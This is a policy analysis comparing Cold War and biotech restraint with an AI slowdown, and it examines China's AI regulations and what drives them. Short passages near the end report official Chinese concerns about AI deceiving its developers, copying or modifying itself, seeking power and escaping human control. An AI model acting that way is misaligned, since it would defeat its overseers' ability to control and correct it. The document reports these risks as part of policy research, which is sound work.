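On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its tactical nuclear weapons, which are shorter-range weapons meant for battlefields and ships, and take its bombers off alert. He challenged the Soviet Union to do the same, and Gorbachev did so eight days later. In January 1992 Bush announced further steps, and Yeltsin responded the next day, according to Koch's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*. By contrast, the treaty on long-range weapons that the two countries signed in July 1991 had taken nine years to negotiate.

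The pledges were neither legally binding nor verifiable, yet they took perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons out of service. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, calls these the deepest reductions to date. The American stockpile halved between 1990 and 1994. Russia's reductions are less clear, because outsiders could see weapons leave their bases but couldn't count how many went into storage or came back out.

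Sokov and Potter found in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* that Moscow's reasons for agreeing were close to Washington's own. After the failed coup of August 1991, both governments feared losing track of small nuclear weapons scattered across the collapsing Soviet Union. Russia was also running out of money. At Payne's symposium, Michaela Dodge argued that lack of funds explained the Russian cuts of the 1990s better than American restraint did, since Russia went back to modernising its arsenal once it could afford to. Lack of funds may well explain the cuts over the decade as a whole, but it doesn't explain why Moscow replied within eight days.

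### The Asilomar rules

Scientists, rather than a government, initiated the restraint on recombinant DNA, a technique for joining genes from different organisms. In July 1974, a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments because they feared creating new germs. The following February, roughly 150 people from several countries, including the Soviet Union, met at Asilomar in California. They replaced most of the pause with safety precautions that became stricter with an experiment's estimated danger, and kept a ban on the riskiest experiments. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), which compares the episode with worries about AI, notes that the conference recommended that the research continue.

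Researchers abroad seem to have respected the pause, and other governments adopted similar rules. Nobody inspected the researchers' laboratories, but academic biologists want to publish, so they would have found it hard to benefit from a secret breach. In the United States, the National Institutes of Health made the Asilomar principles conditions for its grants in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years, when the feared accidents didn't happen. The rules had no effect on Biopreparat, which was secretly working with the same techniques.

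### China's gene-edited babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had altered when they were embryos to make them resistant to HIV. More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned the work almost immediately, and the authorities stopped it. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. The court used that charge because China had no specific criminal offence covering what he had done. A 2003 health ministry rule forbade it but carried no criminal penalty.

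China then changed its law quickly. It approved a national committee on research ethics in 2019. The Civil Code of 2020 requires work on human genes and embryos to protect health and follow ethical standards. Since March 2021, anyone who implants a gene-edited embryo can go to prison for up to seven years.

Foreign norms did contribute. In 2015 the Chinese Academy of Sciences co-hosted a summit in Washington whose organisers called it irresponsible to use gene-edited embryos for pregnancies before the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed. He Jiankui caused a scandal partly because he broke that norm, and the news came out just as scientists were gathering in Hong Kong for the next summit. It is therefore hard to separate the embarrassment abroad from the anger at home.

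The timing suggests that the domestic scandal was the main cause. The ministry rule had existed for fifteen years and the international norm for three, and neither had led to a criminal law. China's leaders acted once a Chinese scientist had embarrassed them. Nor were they matching an American law, since the United States has no federal crime of this kind, only a condition in annual spending bills that stops regulators from considering such trials. Foreign norms probably influenced what China banned, while the scandal determined when it acted and how severely. China also gave up little, because the ban covers pregnancies and leaves laboratory research on embryos legal.

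### What separated matched from unmatched restraint

| One-sided step | Could the rival see compliance? | Value of what the first country gave up | Who was ahead? | Did the rival already want to stop? | Did the rival match it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet test halt, 1958 | Only for larger tests | High | United States | Partly | Yes, for almost three years |
| American pause in atmospheric tests, 1963 | Yes | Moderate | United States | Yes | Yes |
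| American renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 | No | Low | Unclear | No | Only in public |
| Soviet test halt, 1985 | Mostly | High | Roughly level | No | No |
| American withdrawal of tactical weapons, 1991 | Partly | Low by then | Roughly level | Yes | Yes |
| Pause on some DNA experiments, 1974 | Mostly, in open science | Low | United States | Mostly | Yes, in civilian laboratories |

The last two columns match most closely. In the clear successes, the rival already had its own reasons to stop, but in 1969 and 1985 it didn't. Scoville (1977) similarly said that the treaties keeping weapons of mass destruction out of space and off the seabed were easy to agree on because neither superpower wanted the weapons there. This pattern supports Brown over the more hopeful readings of Osgood, since none of these steps clearly changed an unwilling rival's mind. But Osgood was right that willing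 rivals can stay stuck while each waits for the other, and Bush's announcement produced within days an outcome that formal talks might have taken years to reach.

Each side's ability to see what the other was doing affected how long restraint lasted more than whether it started. The 1958 pause in nuclear testing began amid optimism about detecting secret tests and weakened as that optimism faded. The American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969 didn't stop the Soviet program, because the Soviet Union wanted the weapons and could hide them. The Soviet halt to nuclear testing in 1985 was reasonably visible, but the United States kept testing.

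Low military value made it easier for one country to give up a weapon first, but whether its rival followed depended on the rival's own estimate of that value. Nixon's advisers thought biological weapons were nearly useless, while Soviet planners evidently disagreed.

Whether two rivals are roughly level explains less than one might expect about whether both will stop. The United States agreed to stop nuclear testing in 1958 although it was ahead, but in 1985, when the two superpowers were roughly level, only the Soviet Union stopped. The gap may matter more when it is very large. Dodge pointed out in 2021 that American strategic warheads had fallen by more than 60% since the Cold War while China was on track to double its arsenal. China had only a few hundred warheads and the United States had several thousand, so American cuts on that scale gave China no reason to keep its arsenal small.

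Six cases are too few to prove any of this, and historians write more about dramatic successes and failures than about quiet restraint. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) lists several weapons that states have held back on without a formal agreement, including neutron bombs, which kill mainly by radiation.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI progress is harder to detect than a nuclear test, which shakes the ground, because it comes from many small improvements inside data centres. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) therefore concentrates on AI development that needs very large numbers of specialised chips, where checking looks relatively feasible. Better algorithms leave no comparable trace, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes the Biological Weapons Convention as the closest parallel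 to AI's verification problems. If that is right, each government would suspect the other of promising to slow down while quietly continuing. Later proposals for verifying a slowdown try to solve this problem.

If Washington and Beijing agreed to delay only public releases, which anyone can observe, developers could still train models out of sight. Weapons designers similarly moved their tests underground after the 1963 treaty.

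The Cold War governments could also halt their weapons programmes by order, because they owned them and had no customers to lose. In AI, private companies would have to give up revenue. Asilomar is a closer parallel, since the scientists doing the work restrained themselves. But the biotechnology industry barely existed in 1975, and one public funder could impose the rules on most American laboratories. AI developers depend far more on private investors who want growth. The gene-editing comparison is limited for a similar reason. China banned a practice that earned almost nothing, whereas its leaders expect AI to raise productivity across the economy.

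Of these cases, 1991 is the most hopeful precedent for an AI slowdown. Bush and Gorbachev gave up weapons within days of each other because both feared losing control of their own arsenals, and Washington and Beijing could come to share a similar fear about AI. But the weapons given up in 1991 were becoming less useful, while frontier AI becomes more valuable every year.

Osgood's advice is also harder to follow in AI. A government can resume nuclear tests within weeks, as both superpowers did in 1961, without losing much. An American developer can restart training just as easily, but it can't recover the months in which a competitor caught up. The American lead would survive a short pause made as an opening offer, but not the long series of unanswered steps that Osgood thought might be necessary.

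## What China's AI rules require and whether they slowed its developers

China's AI rules are a better test than its ban on gene-edited pregnancies of what Beijing will impose on an industry it wants to succeed. The AI rules burden companies that the state also subsidises, whereas China gave up little by banning gene-edited pregnancies. The most demanding of the AI rules is the 2023 regulation on generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio or video).

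### From training data to public release

A Chinese company that offers a chatbot to the public must follow the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the CAC and six other state bodies issued and which took effect in August 2023. The company must use lawfully obtained training data, take steps against discrimination, and keep out content that the state forbids, such as pornography or calls to overthrow the socialist system. If the service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, as most public chatbots could, the company must also carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator.

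A technical standard sets out the tests. The current one, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect in November 2025 and keeps most of the numbers in TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). It is formally only a recommended standard, but it exists to support filing, so a company that ignores it is unlikely to have its filing approved. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and MiniMax helped draft it.

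The company starts with its training data. Before collecting from a source, such as a website, it checks a random sample, and it can't use the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It checks again after collection and then filters everything that remains. In the standard's reference method, people read at least 4,000 random items and must find at least 96% of them clean. Software also checks at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must be clean.

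Next the company tests the model's answers. It builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, and should update it every month. Eight of the risks concern politics and public order, including subversion, separatism and terrorism, and nine concern discrimination. The rest include violations of copyright and privacy and, for sensitive uses such as medicine, inaccuracy. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

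Sheehan describes this as a requirement for "correct" answers to at least 90% of the questions. Strictly, an answer passes if it contains nothing forbidden, so an evasive answer could pass. A second test limits evasion. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, but no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The second sample comes from a bank that must include questions about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse all questions about China.

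A model could reach the required 90% average while failing every question on subversion if the bank holds only the minimum of 50, which is 2.5% of the total. Officials seem to check for this themselves. Singer and Sheehan (2025) report in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that specialised CAC teams have focused strongly on politically sensitive questions when auditing companies.

The company then files its results. Under the 2024 version, it could hire an outside assessor or do the assessment itself, in which case the managers responsible had to sign the report. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, explain that a generative AI product needs two filings, one with the central CAC for its algorithm and one with the provincial office for the service. An application that merely calls a model already on file needs only a simpler local registration. Companies wait for officials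 to accept a filing before they launch, so it works much like a licence.

After release, the company must display its filing number, monitor what users type, and correct the model when it produces illegal content. Regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend the service, and other laws add penalties. In the first phase of a 2026 enforcement campaign, officials acted against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal content, according to CAC figures relayed in the law firm Merits & Tree's bulletin *人工智能月刊* (2026). Most of those products were presumably small apps, since China has far fewer major chatbots than that. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the 2025 standard, questions whether regulators can enforce the standard's stricter parts given fierce competition and rapid model updates.

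### The other binding rules

The generative AI regulation builds on two earlier ones, and two more have followed. The table draws on Singer and Sheehan and on the law firm overview *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* by 解, 任 and 周 (2026). For AI companions, it draws on GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026).

| Subject | In force since | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | File algorithms that can sway public opinion; let users switch off personalised recommendations; no unfair price differences between customers |
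| Deepfakes ("deep synthesis") | January 2023 | Label generated media; check users' real names; file algorithms |
| Generative AI | August 2023 | Vet training data; test answers; file before public release |
| Labelling of AI content | September 2025 | Add a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata |
| Human-like AI companions | July 2026 | Manage safety from launch to shutdown; keep users' conversations from third parties |

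Some of these provisions are hard for companies to comply with and for regulators to enforce. Singer and Sheehan give the example of a requirement that recommendation algorithms "actively transmit positive energy". The first two rules mattered more for creating a registry of algorithms and giving a group of officials experience in questioning AI companies.

The rule on companions may have had a more visible effect. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, two of China's main chatbots, announced that they would close their personalised AI agents on 15 July 2026, the day the rule took effect. Doubao called this a "product adjustment". *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) quotes an industry observer who thought compliance and poor commercial prospects were both reasons.

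### The guidelines on AI agents

In May 2026 the CAC, the planning ministry and the industry ministry issued guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The guidelines tell developers to get better at detecting, interrupting and blocking an agent's improper behaviour and at recovering from it, according to AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). They also call for users to keep the final say over an agent's decisions. They list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside more familiar ones such as data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a system learns from.

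Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* considers the document highly significant because Chinese regulators had not previously addressed agents separately. But the document binds developers only weakly. It is titled "Implementation Opinions", and Chinese government opinions normally set goals for officials, while measures such as those of 2023 give officials penalties to impose. Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) likewise describes the text as high-level opinions that prepare for later regulation. For now, a company whose agent misbehaves faces more legal risk from the existing rules on public chatbots and companions.

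The same document is meant to spread agents through the economy. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) presents it as part of the AI Plus policy. In a voluntary industry pact of November 2026, twenty organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, promised better security for agents and faster deployment in manufacturing, as ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) reports.

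### Delays, departures and faster approvals

The 2023 regulation slowed companies down at first. Sheehan writes that some waited several months for permission to launch, while others looked at the requirements and switched from generative AI to industrial uses of the technology. He doesn't say how many switched, and some might have done so anyway because the generative AI market was crowded and expensive.

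The delays would probably have been worse under the original draft. In April 2023 the CAC proposed that developers guarantee the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data, a requirement that Singer and Sheehan call effectively impossible to meet. Scholars published objections, and companies, especially Baidu, lobbied quietly. The July version requires only that developers take "effective measures" to increase these qualities. Later changes also loosened part of the technical standard. The 2024 version barred companies from training on information that China blocks online, which, taken literally, would rule out much of the foreign internet. The main chapters of the 2025 version omit this ban but add detail on copyright and personal data.

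The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has approved more generative AI services per month each year. It had 64 on file at the end of 2023 and 302 a year later (Cui, *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*, 2025). The total reached 748 by the end of 2025 (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026) and 1,245 by 31 October 2026, with another 955 applications on the simpler local register (CAC, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, 2026). New filings averaged about 20 a month in 2024, 37 in 2025 and 50 in the first ten months of 2026.

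These counts include only successful filings. The CAC doesn't publish how many companies applied, how many it turned away or how long they waited, so the increase could come from more applicants as well as quicker reviews. Some direct evidence of quicker reviews comes from Beijing, the city with the most filed models. Officials there said in February 2026 that one-to-one guidance for applicants had cut the average filing time to two months (GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026)). Sheehan attributes the quicker reviews to officials' growing experience with testing.

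The rules also did not keep AI from the public. *China records sharp rise in number of generative AI users* (Cao, 2026) reports that China had 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, well over twice as many as a year earlier.

### Did regulation and competitiveness prove compatible?

In a June 2026 commentary, Sheehan responded to Trump's reason for cancelling the executive order. He argues that China had the most extensive and burdensome AI rules in the world for four years and largely caught up with the United States in that time. He concludes that a country can regulate AI heavily and still compete, though he doesn't claim that the rules helped. He therefore thinks Americans are mistaken to cite China as a reason to oppose much lighter rules.

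"Largely caught up" is too strong if the gap is measured in months, because the estimates of six to eight months from Epoch AI and CAISI look more like a steady gap than a closing one. But Sheehan's argument doesn't depend on China having caught up. When the regulation took effect in mid-2023, Chinese models were far behind and seemed likely to fall further behind, and none of these estimates suggests that they did.

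The rules may account for part of the six-month gap, because CAISI compares release dates. If a Chinese company finishes a model and then waits two months for its filing, the gap includes that wait, and the real difference in ability to train models would be four months. Two months is an upper limit, since a company that updates a chatbot already on file may not have to wait at all. Under the 2025 standard, it should organise its own new assessment after a major update.

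Nobody can observe how Chinese developers would have done without the rules. Sheehan himself thinks that policy matters far less than capital, researchers and computing power. If he is right, those strengths could have helped Chinese developers do well even if the rules held them back a little. China's record therefore shows that rules like these didn't stop it from competing, but it doesn't rule out that they slowed its developers.

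American opponents of regulation could also point out that Beijing softened its rules because it was behind. Singer and Sheehan argue that since 2017 China's leaders have repeatedly tightened control when they felt technologically strong and loosened it when they felt weak. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made them feel weak, and they were willing to give up some control to catch up. On this reading, regulation and competitiveness were compatible partly because officials kept adjusting the rules to make them so. Sheehan would probably accept much of this, since he counts flexibility among the reasons for China's success. He praises China for issuing narrow rules quickly, reusing the tools of earlier rules, and leaving details to standards that companies help write.

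Chinese developers also have an advantage over American ones because the 2023 regulation covers only services offered to the public in mainland China. The authorities can block foreign chatbots that don't comply, so every competitor in that market must meet the same requirements, and a Chinese company can sell abroad without meeting them. An American law on frontier models would more likely apply to the model itself, so it would still bind American developers in markets where they compete with Chinese ones.

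Even with these reservations, Sheehan's evidence refutes the claim that any testing requirement would give China the lead. Chinese developers have to vet their data, get their models through tests with thousands of questions and wait for approval, yet they have stayed within about six to eight months of the frontier with much less computing power. The American order of June 2026 is less demanding, since it is voluntary and asks participating developers for thirty days.

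### What the rules leave alone

The rules hardly affect the speed of training, so none of this is much evidence about pacing. Article 2 of the 2023 regulation exempts companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A developer can therefore train the largest model its chips allow, use it internally and start on the next one, all without filing anything. When it releases a model to the public, the standard restricts what kind of data the model was trained on, but not the amount of data or computing power used or how capable the model may be.

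A model can also pass all of the tests and still be very good at hacking or at deceiving its developers. The 2024 version advised companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for uses such as writing malware and making biological or chemical weapons. But it attached no test or threshold to this advice, and the passage is missing from the main chapters of the 2025 standard. Loss of control now appears mainly in guidance such as the non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework, whose third version came out in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

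The rules have given Beijing the capacity to regulate AI further. The CAC knows which companies offer major models, has officials who understand testing, and can demand explanations of training data during an inspection. If the leadership wanted to test models for dangerous abilities before release, it could add questions to a system that already works. Limiting training would be a bigger step, because regulators would need authority over models that never reach the public and a way to monitor data centres. China still has no general AI law that could grant this authority, although in July 2026 the planning ministry called for faster work on one, according to Merits & Tree.

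### The push for adoption

While the CAC vets chatbots, most of the Chinese state is trying to get more people to use them. In October 2025 the Party published its proposals for the 2026–2030 Five-Year Plan. They call for extending AI Plus across industry, culture, public welfare and government, and, in the same passage, for better AI laws and ethical rules. AI Plus aims for more than 70% uptake of smart devices and AI agents by 2027.

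Local governments set their own targets based on these goals. The Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), the city's AI plan for the same five years, aims for over 90% uptake by 2030 and core AI industries worth more than 250 billion yuan. Liaoning, a province known for heavy industry, is targeting an AI sector worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. Singer and Sheehan describe AI Plus as more a rallying cry than a detailed policy. Provincial officials respond because they want investment and a chance to show their competence.

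Shanghai also subsidises AI development and use through three kinds of voucher, described in a call for applications, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026). One helps companies rent computing power to develop or use large models and agents, one covers fees for using other companies' models, and one helps companies buy training data. The first and third subsidise development directly, so in Shanghai at least, the state is paying for inputs that a policy of slowing AI development would restrict.

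The CAC restricts what chatbots tell the public, but it also helps promote most other uses of AI. It is one of the eight bodies behind MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), a plan to bring AI into factories. This makes it hard to see the CAC as a means of slowing AI in general.

China could in principle train new models more slowly and keep spreading the ones it has, but this would be politically awkward. Officials in dozens of cities have promised growth in AI, and many would see a national limit on training as a threat to their targets.

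### The campaign against technology companies

Beijing has overridden interests like these before, cracking down on some of the country's most successful private companies between 2020 and 2022. At the last minute, regulators stopped a share sale by the payments company Ant Group that would have been the largest in history. They fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices and opened a cybersecurity investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi immediately after it listed its shares in the United States. The government also wiped out most of the for-profit tutoring industry, which had been worth tens of billions of dollars. State entities took board seats at some companies.

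The campaign shows that Chinese leaders don't always put growth and technology companies first. They accepted large losses because they thought private companies had gained too much power over money, data and public life. Their motives were mixed, and some of the measures, such as the Alibaba fine, resemble ordinary competition policy. Still, they acted without being prompted by any American rule, and despite the fear of falling behind the United States.

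The crackdown on technology companies is weaker evidence about frontier AI. Its main targets were payments, shopping, taxis and tutoring, and the leadership did not see any of these as a contest it had to win against America. Singer and Sheehan add that the timing was favourable. The economy grew by 8.4% in 2021, and many in the Party believed that China had caught up in AI or even moved ahead, because of its success in facial recognition. When ChatGPT undermined that belief and growth fell to about 3% in 2022, the government shifted back towards helping companies.

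Beijing's recent treatment of DeepSeek suggests that it currently sees losing technology and talent to other countries as the main risk. After the company's success in early 2025, provincial authorities reportedly began to screen its investors, and some of its staff had to hand in their passports. These measures cost DeepSeek money and restrict its freedom, but they are not meant to slow its work. The leadership would accept the drawbacks of limiting training only if it saw very capable AI as in itself a danger to Party rule.

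## Whether domestic incidents drive Chinese AI rules

A serious accident at home might convince China's leaders that AI is dangerous. A domestic scandal led China to criminalize gene-edited pregnancies in a little over two years, and some of its AI rules seem to have begun in a similar way. If this is the usual pattern, China's next AI rule depends less on American restraint than on problems in Chinese apps and laboratories.

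### The policy funnel

Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, traced the terms and clauses in the finished rules back to their origins. He describes the process as a "policy funnel" with four layers. It starts with a change in the real world, such as a new kind of app or a public scandal. Xi's priorities and Party ideology then shape whether officials see the change as a problem, and what kind of problem. Scholars, think tanks, journalists and company lobbyists argue over solutions, and finally the ministries and Party bodies write the text. An issue can move back and forth between these layers several times.

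The last layer is open to outsiders. According to *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024), a bureau inside the CAC writes the draft, and officials may consult more than a hundred experts on a single rule, some of whom write parts of it. The draft then goes to the CAC's other bureaus, to other ministries, to the public, and back to the ministries. Ministries that sign the final version can add their own concerns. For example, the ban on using algorithms for unfair competition probably came from the antitrust regulator.

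Xi seems to have taken little part in the details of the AI rules. Sheehan notes that state media have not described him as directing them, though they often describe him that way in other fields. The rules also lack the uncompromising style of policies that Xi managed closely, such as the pandemic lockdowns.

The funnel is a good description of how a concern becomes a rule, but it predicts little. It allows for every influence, so almost any history would fit it. Sheehan also starts from existing rules, so his method can't show how many problems entered the funnel without becoming rules.

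### How to tell the explanations apart

An incident in China, a threat to the Party's control of information, or a technical shock from abroad could start the process of making Chinese AI rules.

If domestic incidents matter most, a rule should follow soon after a Chinese case and contain clauses that address it, and the same harm in another country should not have been enough to prompt the rule. If control of information matters most, officials should act even when nobody has been hurt, and most of the rule's text should concern what people read and see. If foreign technology matters most, a rule should follow the release of a foreign product before the product has had time to do much harm in China.

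What drafters say privately about their reasons is useful evidence. Official explanations are less useful, because they tend to list every possible reason.

### News feeds and delivery riders

The rule on recommendation algorithms began with Toutiao, a ByteDance news app that used an algorithm to choose stories for each reader. It was China's most popular news app by 2016. That December, its founder, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine that Toutiao didn't need an editor-in-chief and shouldn't teach its users values. Within weeks, the Party's newspaper, the People's Daily, replied that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more.

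Pressure on the company grew over the next sixteen months. The People's Daily website published attacks on recommendation algorithms on three consecutive days in September 2017. In December the CAC's Beijing office called in Toutiao's managers, and two days later the app replaced its social news feed with one that promoted the Party's message. The following April, the CAC made app stores remove Toutiao for three weeks.

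Toutiao had faults, including misleading medical advertisements, but Sheehan concludes that the Party's main worry was losing the power to decide which stories people see. With earlier media, the Party could always hold a person responsible for featuring a story. This origin fits the information-control explanation much better than the incident explanation. The rule also took a long time to develop. The CAC had an industry alliance study the technology in 2019, the Party's Central Committee called for regulation in December 2020, and the CAC published a draft in August 2021.

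One clause of the algorithm rule did come from a domestic incident. In September 2020 the magazine Renwu published a long article on food delivery riders, whose apps set such short delivery times that riders ran red lights and sometimes died. The article spread quickly online, and state media joined in the criticism. In July 2021 seven agencies told the platforms to stop using "the strictest algorithm" to set riders' targets, and the algorithm rule gained a clause on workers' pay and rest. Advisers who helped draft the rule told Sheehan that the article had prompted this clause. The clause has no obvious connection to the CAC's usual concerns, so it is the clearest evidence for the incident theory.

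### Face-swapping

Deepfakes first became a public issue in the United States in late 2017, when a Reddit user put celebrities' faces on performers in pornographic films. Chinese state media were covering the subject by August 2018, mostly citing American research. But Chinese lawmakers acted only after a case in China. In February 2019 someone replaced one well-known actress's face with another's in a clip from an old television series, and the video went viral. Two months later, a legislative committee added a ban on faking a person's likeness to the draft civil code.

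That August, the face-swapping app Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days, and users began to worry about their privacy. By November, the CAC and two other agencies had issued a rule on online audio and video that required labels on deepfakes. Sheehan says the rule was probably a "slapdash response" to the outcry. The CAC's published explanation of the 2019 rule instead emphasized that deepfakes could threaten political and national security as well as people's rights. Both motives were probably real, since the outcry explains the timing and the CAC's concern with false news explains much of the content.

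A fuller rule took three more years, and companies influenced it. In 2020 a research institute at Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, argued that the word "deepfake" stigmatised a useful technology and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. The CAC used that term when it published a draft in January 2022. The change may have worked against Tencent, because the new term covered far more than face-swapping, including text written by AI.

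The 2025 labelling rule has no obvious trigger of its own. It added detail to a duty already in the deepfake rules, and a technical standard for the labels took effect the same day.

### ChatGPT

The CAC and two ministries signed the final deepfake rule on 25 November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT five days later. The rule's wording already covered AI-generated text, but officials decided it wasn't enough. The CAC published a draft rule on generative AI on 11 April 2023, a little over four months after ChatGPT's release.

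No Chinese chatbot had caused a notable scandal when the draft came out. Baidu had released its chatbot just a month earlier, and only to invited users. The foreign-shock explanation therefore fits the timing best, and control of information explains why the draft was so strict. The official explanation of the final rule lists false information, privacy, data security and discrimination as problems the technology had caused, but names no case. It also cites Xi's instruction to the Politburo to support general AI while guarding against its risks. Xi gave that instruction at the end of April, after the draft came out, which supports Sheehan's view that Xi sets a direction and leaves the drafting to others.

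### AI companions

Companion apps let people talk to an invented character who acts as a friend, a partner or a dead relative. The Chinese state promoted these apps before regulating them. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) points out that the 2017 national AI plan asked for assistants capable of emotional interaction, and that the 2025 AI Plus policy called for faster development of companion apps.

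The best-known early problems in China involved sexual content. In April 2023 the developer MiniMax withdrew its companion app Glow from several app stores because of pornographic content, according to the online magazine Sixth Tone. In June 2025 Shanghai's internet regulator summoned the operator of another app, Zhumengdao, over vulgar content (MLex's *China AI chatbot operator summoned by Shanghai regulator over content moderation failures* (2025)).

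But the CAC's draft rule of 27 December 2025 was mainly about dependence and suicide, and the most influential case was American. A 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself in February 2024 after sharing suicidal thoughts with a character on the app Character.AI, and his mother sued. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, write that Chinese policy discussions frequently cited this case and that China had not had a case as highly publicised. In September 2025, three months before the draft, TC260 added dependence on companion apps to the risks in its AI Safety Governance Framework.

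There had also been harm in China. CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI* mentions a Chinese teenager who became addicted to a chatbot and injured herself under its influence. 贾 and 龙 (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, cite media reports that extreme incidents had made regulation more urgent. Still, the companion rule fits none of the three explanations well. It seems to have been prompted largely by a foreign incident, rather than by a domestic one or by a foreign technology.

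The CAC and four other agencies issued the final version on 10 April 2026. It covers services that imitate a human personality and keep up an emotional relationship with the user, but not ordinary customer service, work assistants or research tools. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* describes its main requirements:

- **All users:** A provider must not design a service to create emotional dependence or replace real relationships, or manipulate users into decisions that harm them. It must tell them that they are talking to AI, remind them to take a break after two hours, and warn them if they seem too dependent.
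- **Minors:** A provider must not offer them virtual partners or relatives. For other companion services, children under 14 need a parent's consent.
- **Crises:** If a user seems suicidal, the provider must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The draft had gone further and required a human to take over the conversation.
- **Safety assessments:** A provider must assess the service at launch, after major technical changes, and when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly ones. Provincial officials review the reports, and app stores must check that one exists.

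Large companies reacted quickly. Tencent removed the companions from its chatbot Yuanbao on 30 June, about two weeks before Doubao and Qwen closed theirs. Doubao had roughly 345 million monthly users in March, and Qwen had roughly 166 million. Some users mourned characters modelled on people they had lost. ByteDance sent Doubao's users to its separate companion app, Maoxiang, and other chatbots reported that users were arriving from the closed services, so much of the activity probably moved elsewhere.

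Dates for each rule make the differences easier to see:

| Rule or clause | Likely trigger | Time from trigger to first draft | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | Toutiao, under attack from December 2016 | 4 years 8 months | Control of information |
| Clause on delivery riders | Renwu article, September 2020 | 11 months | Domestic incident |
| Deepfakes | Face-swap video, February 2019 | Almost 3 years, with a stopgap rule after 9 months | Domestic incident and control of information |
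| Generative AI | ChatGPT, November 2022 | A little over 4 months | Foreign technology and control of information |
| AI companions | Florida death, February 2024; Zhumengdao case, June 2025 | 22 months; 6 months | Foreign incident, with smaller domestic ones |

Domestic incidents explain some of the rules' timing and content, but only the clause on delivery riders stems almost entirely from one. Officials seem to act fastest when a new technology threatens their control of information and the public is already paying attention.

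### Incidents without rules and rules without incidents

For years, some serious harms in China led to no AI rule. In 2016, a student died after a bogus treatment he had found through an advertisement on Baidu's search engine. The public was furious, and the government cracked down on medical advertising. At a forum on the case, the legal scholar Liu Deliang proposed a public registry of algorithms that would include Baidu's. China didn't create a registry until its 2021 algorithm rule, after the Party had become worried about Toutiao.

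The delivery riders' case shows that harm doesn't count as an incident until the right people publicise it. Riders had been striking for several years before the Renwu article, and police often detained the strike leaders. In January 2021, a few months after the article, a rider set himself on fire over unpaid wages, and shortly afterwards police arrested a prominent labour organiser. Sheehan says the state's standard response is to arrest people who organise without permission while also trying to remove the cause of the anger. The CAC monitors and censors online discussion, so it notices public outcry early and can also help decide whether the outcry grows.

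China's rules on driver assistance are better evidence for the incident theory. On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi electric car crashed on a motorway in Anhui province shortly after its driver-assistance system had been steering, and three students died. Within three weeks the industry ministry had called in carmakers and told them not to advertise such systems as "autonomous" or "smart" driving. It published draft compulsory safety standards in September. But the ministry had already tightened its supervision of the cars' software updates a month before the crash, so the crash was not the only cause.

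China began planning for loss of control over AI without any known domestic accident. The first AI Safety Governance Framework, in September 2024, warned that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. The 2025 version added a sudden leap in intelligence before these steps. According to AsiaOne, an expert commentary on the CAC's website explained that the new principle of "preventing loss of control" was meant to guard against threats to human survival. The guidelines on AI agents followed in May 2026. All of these documents are weak compared with the binding rules, so experts' foresight may be enough to get a risk onto an official list but not to produce penalties.

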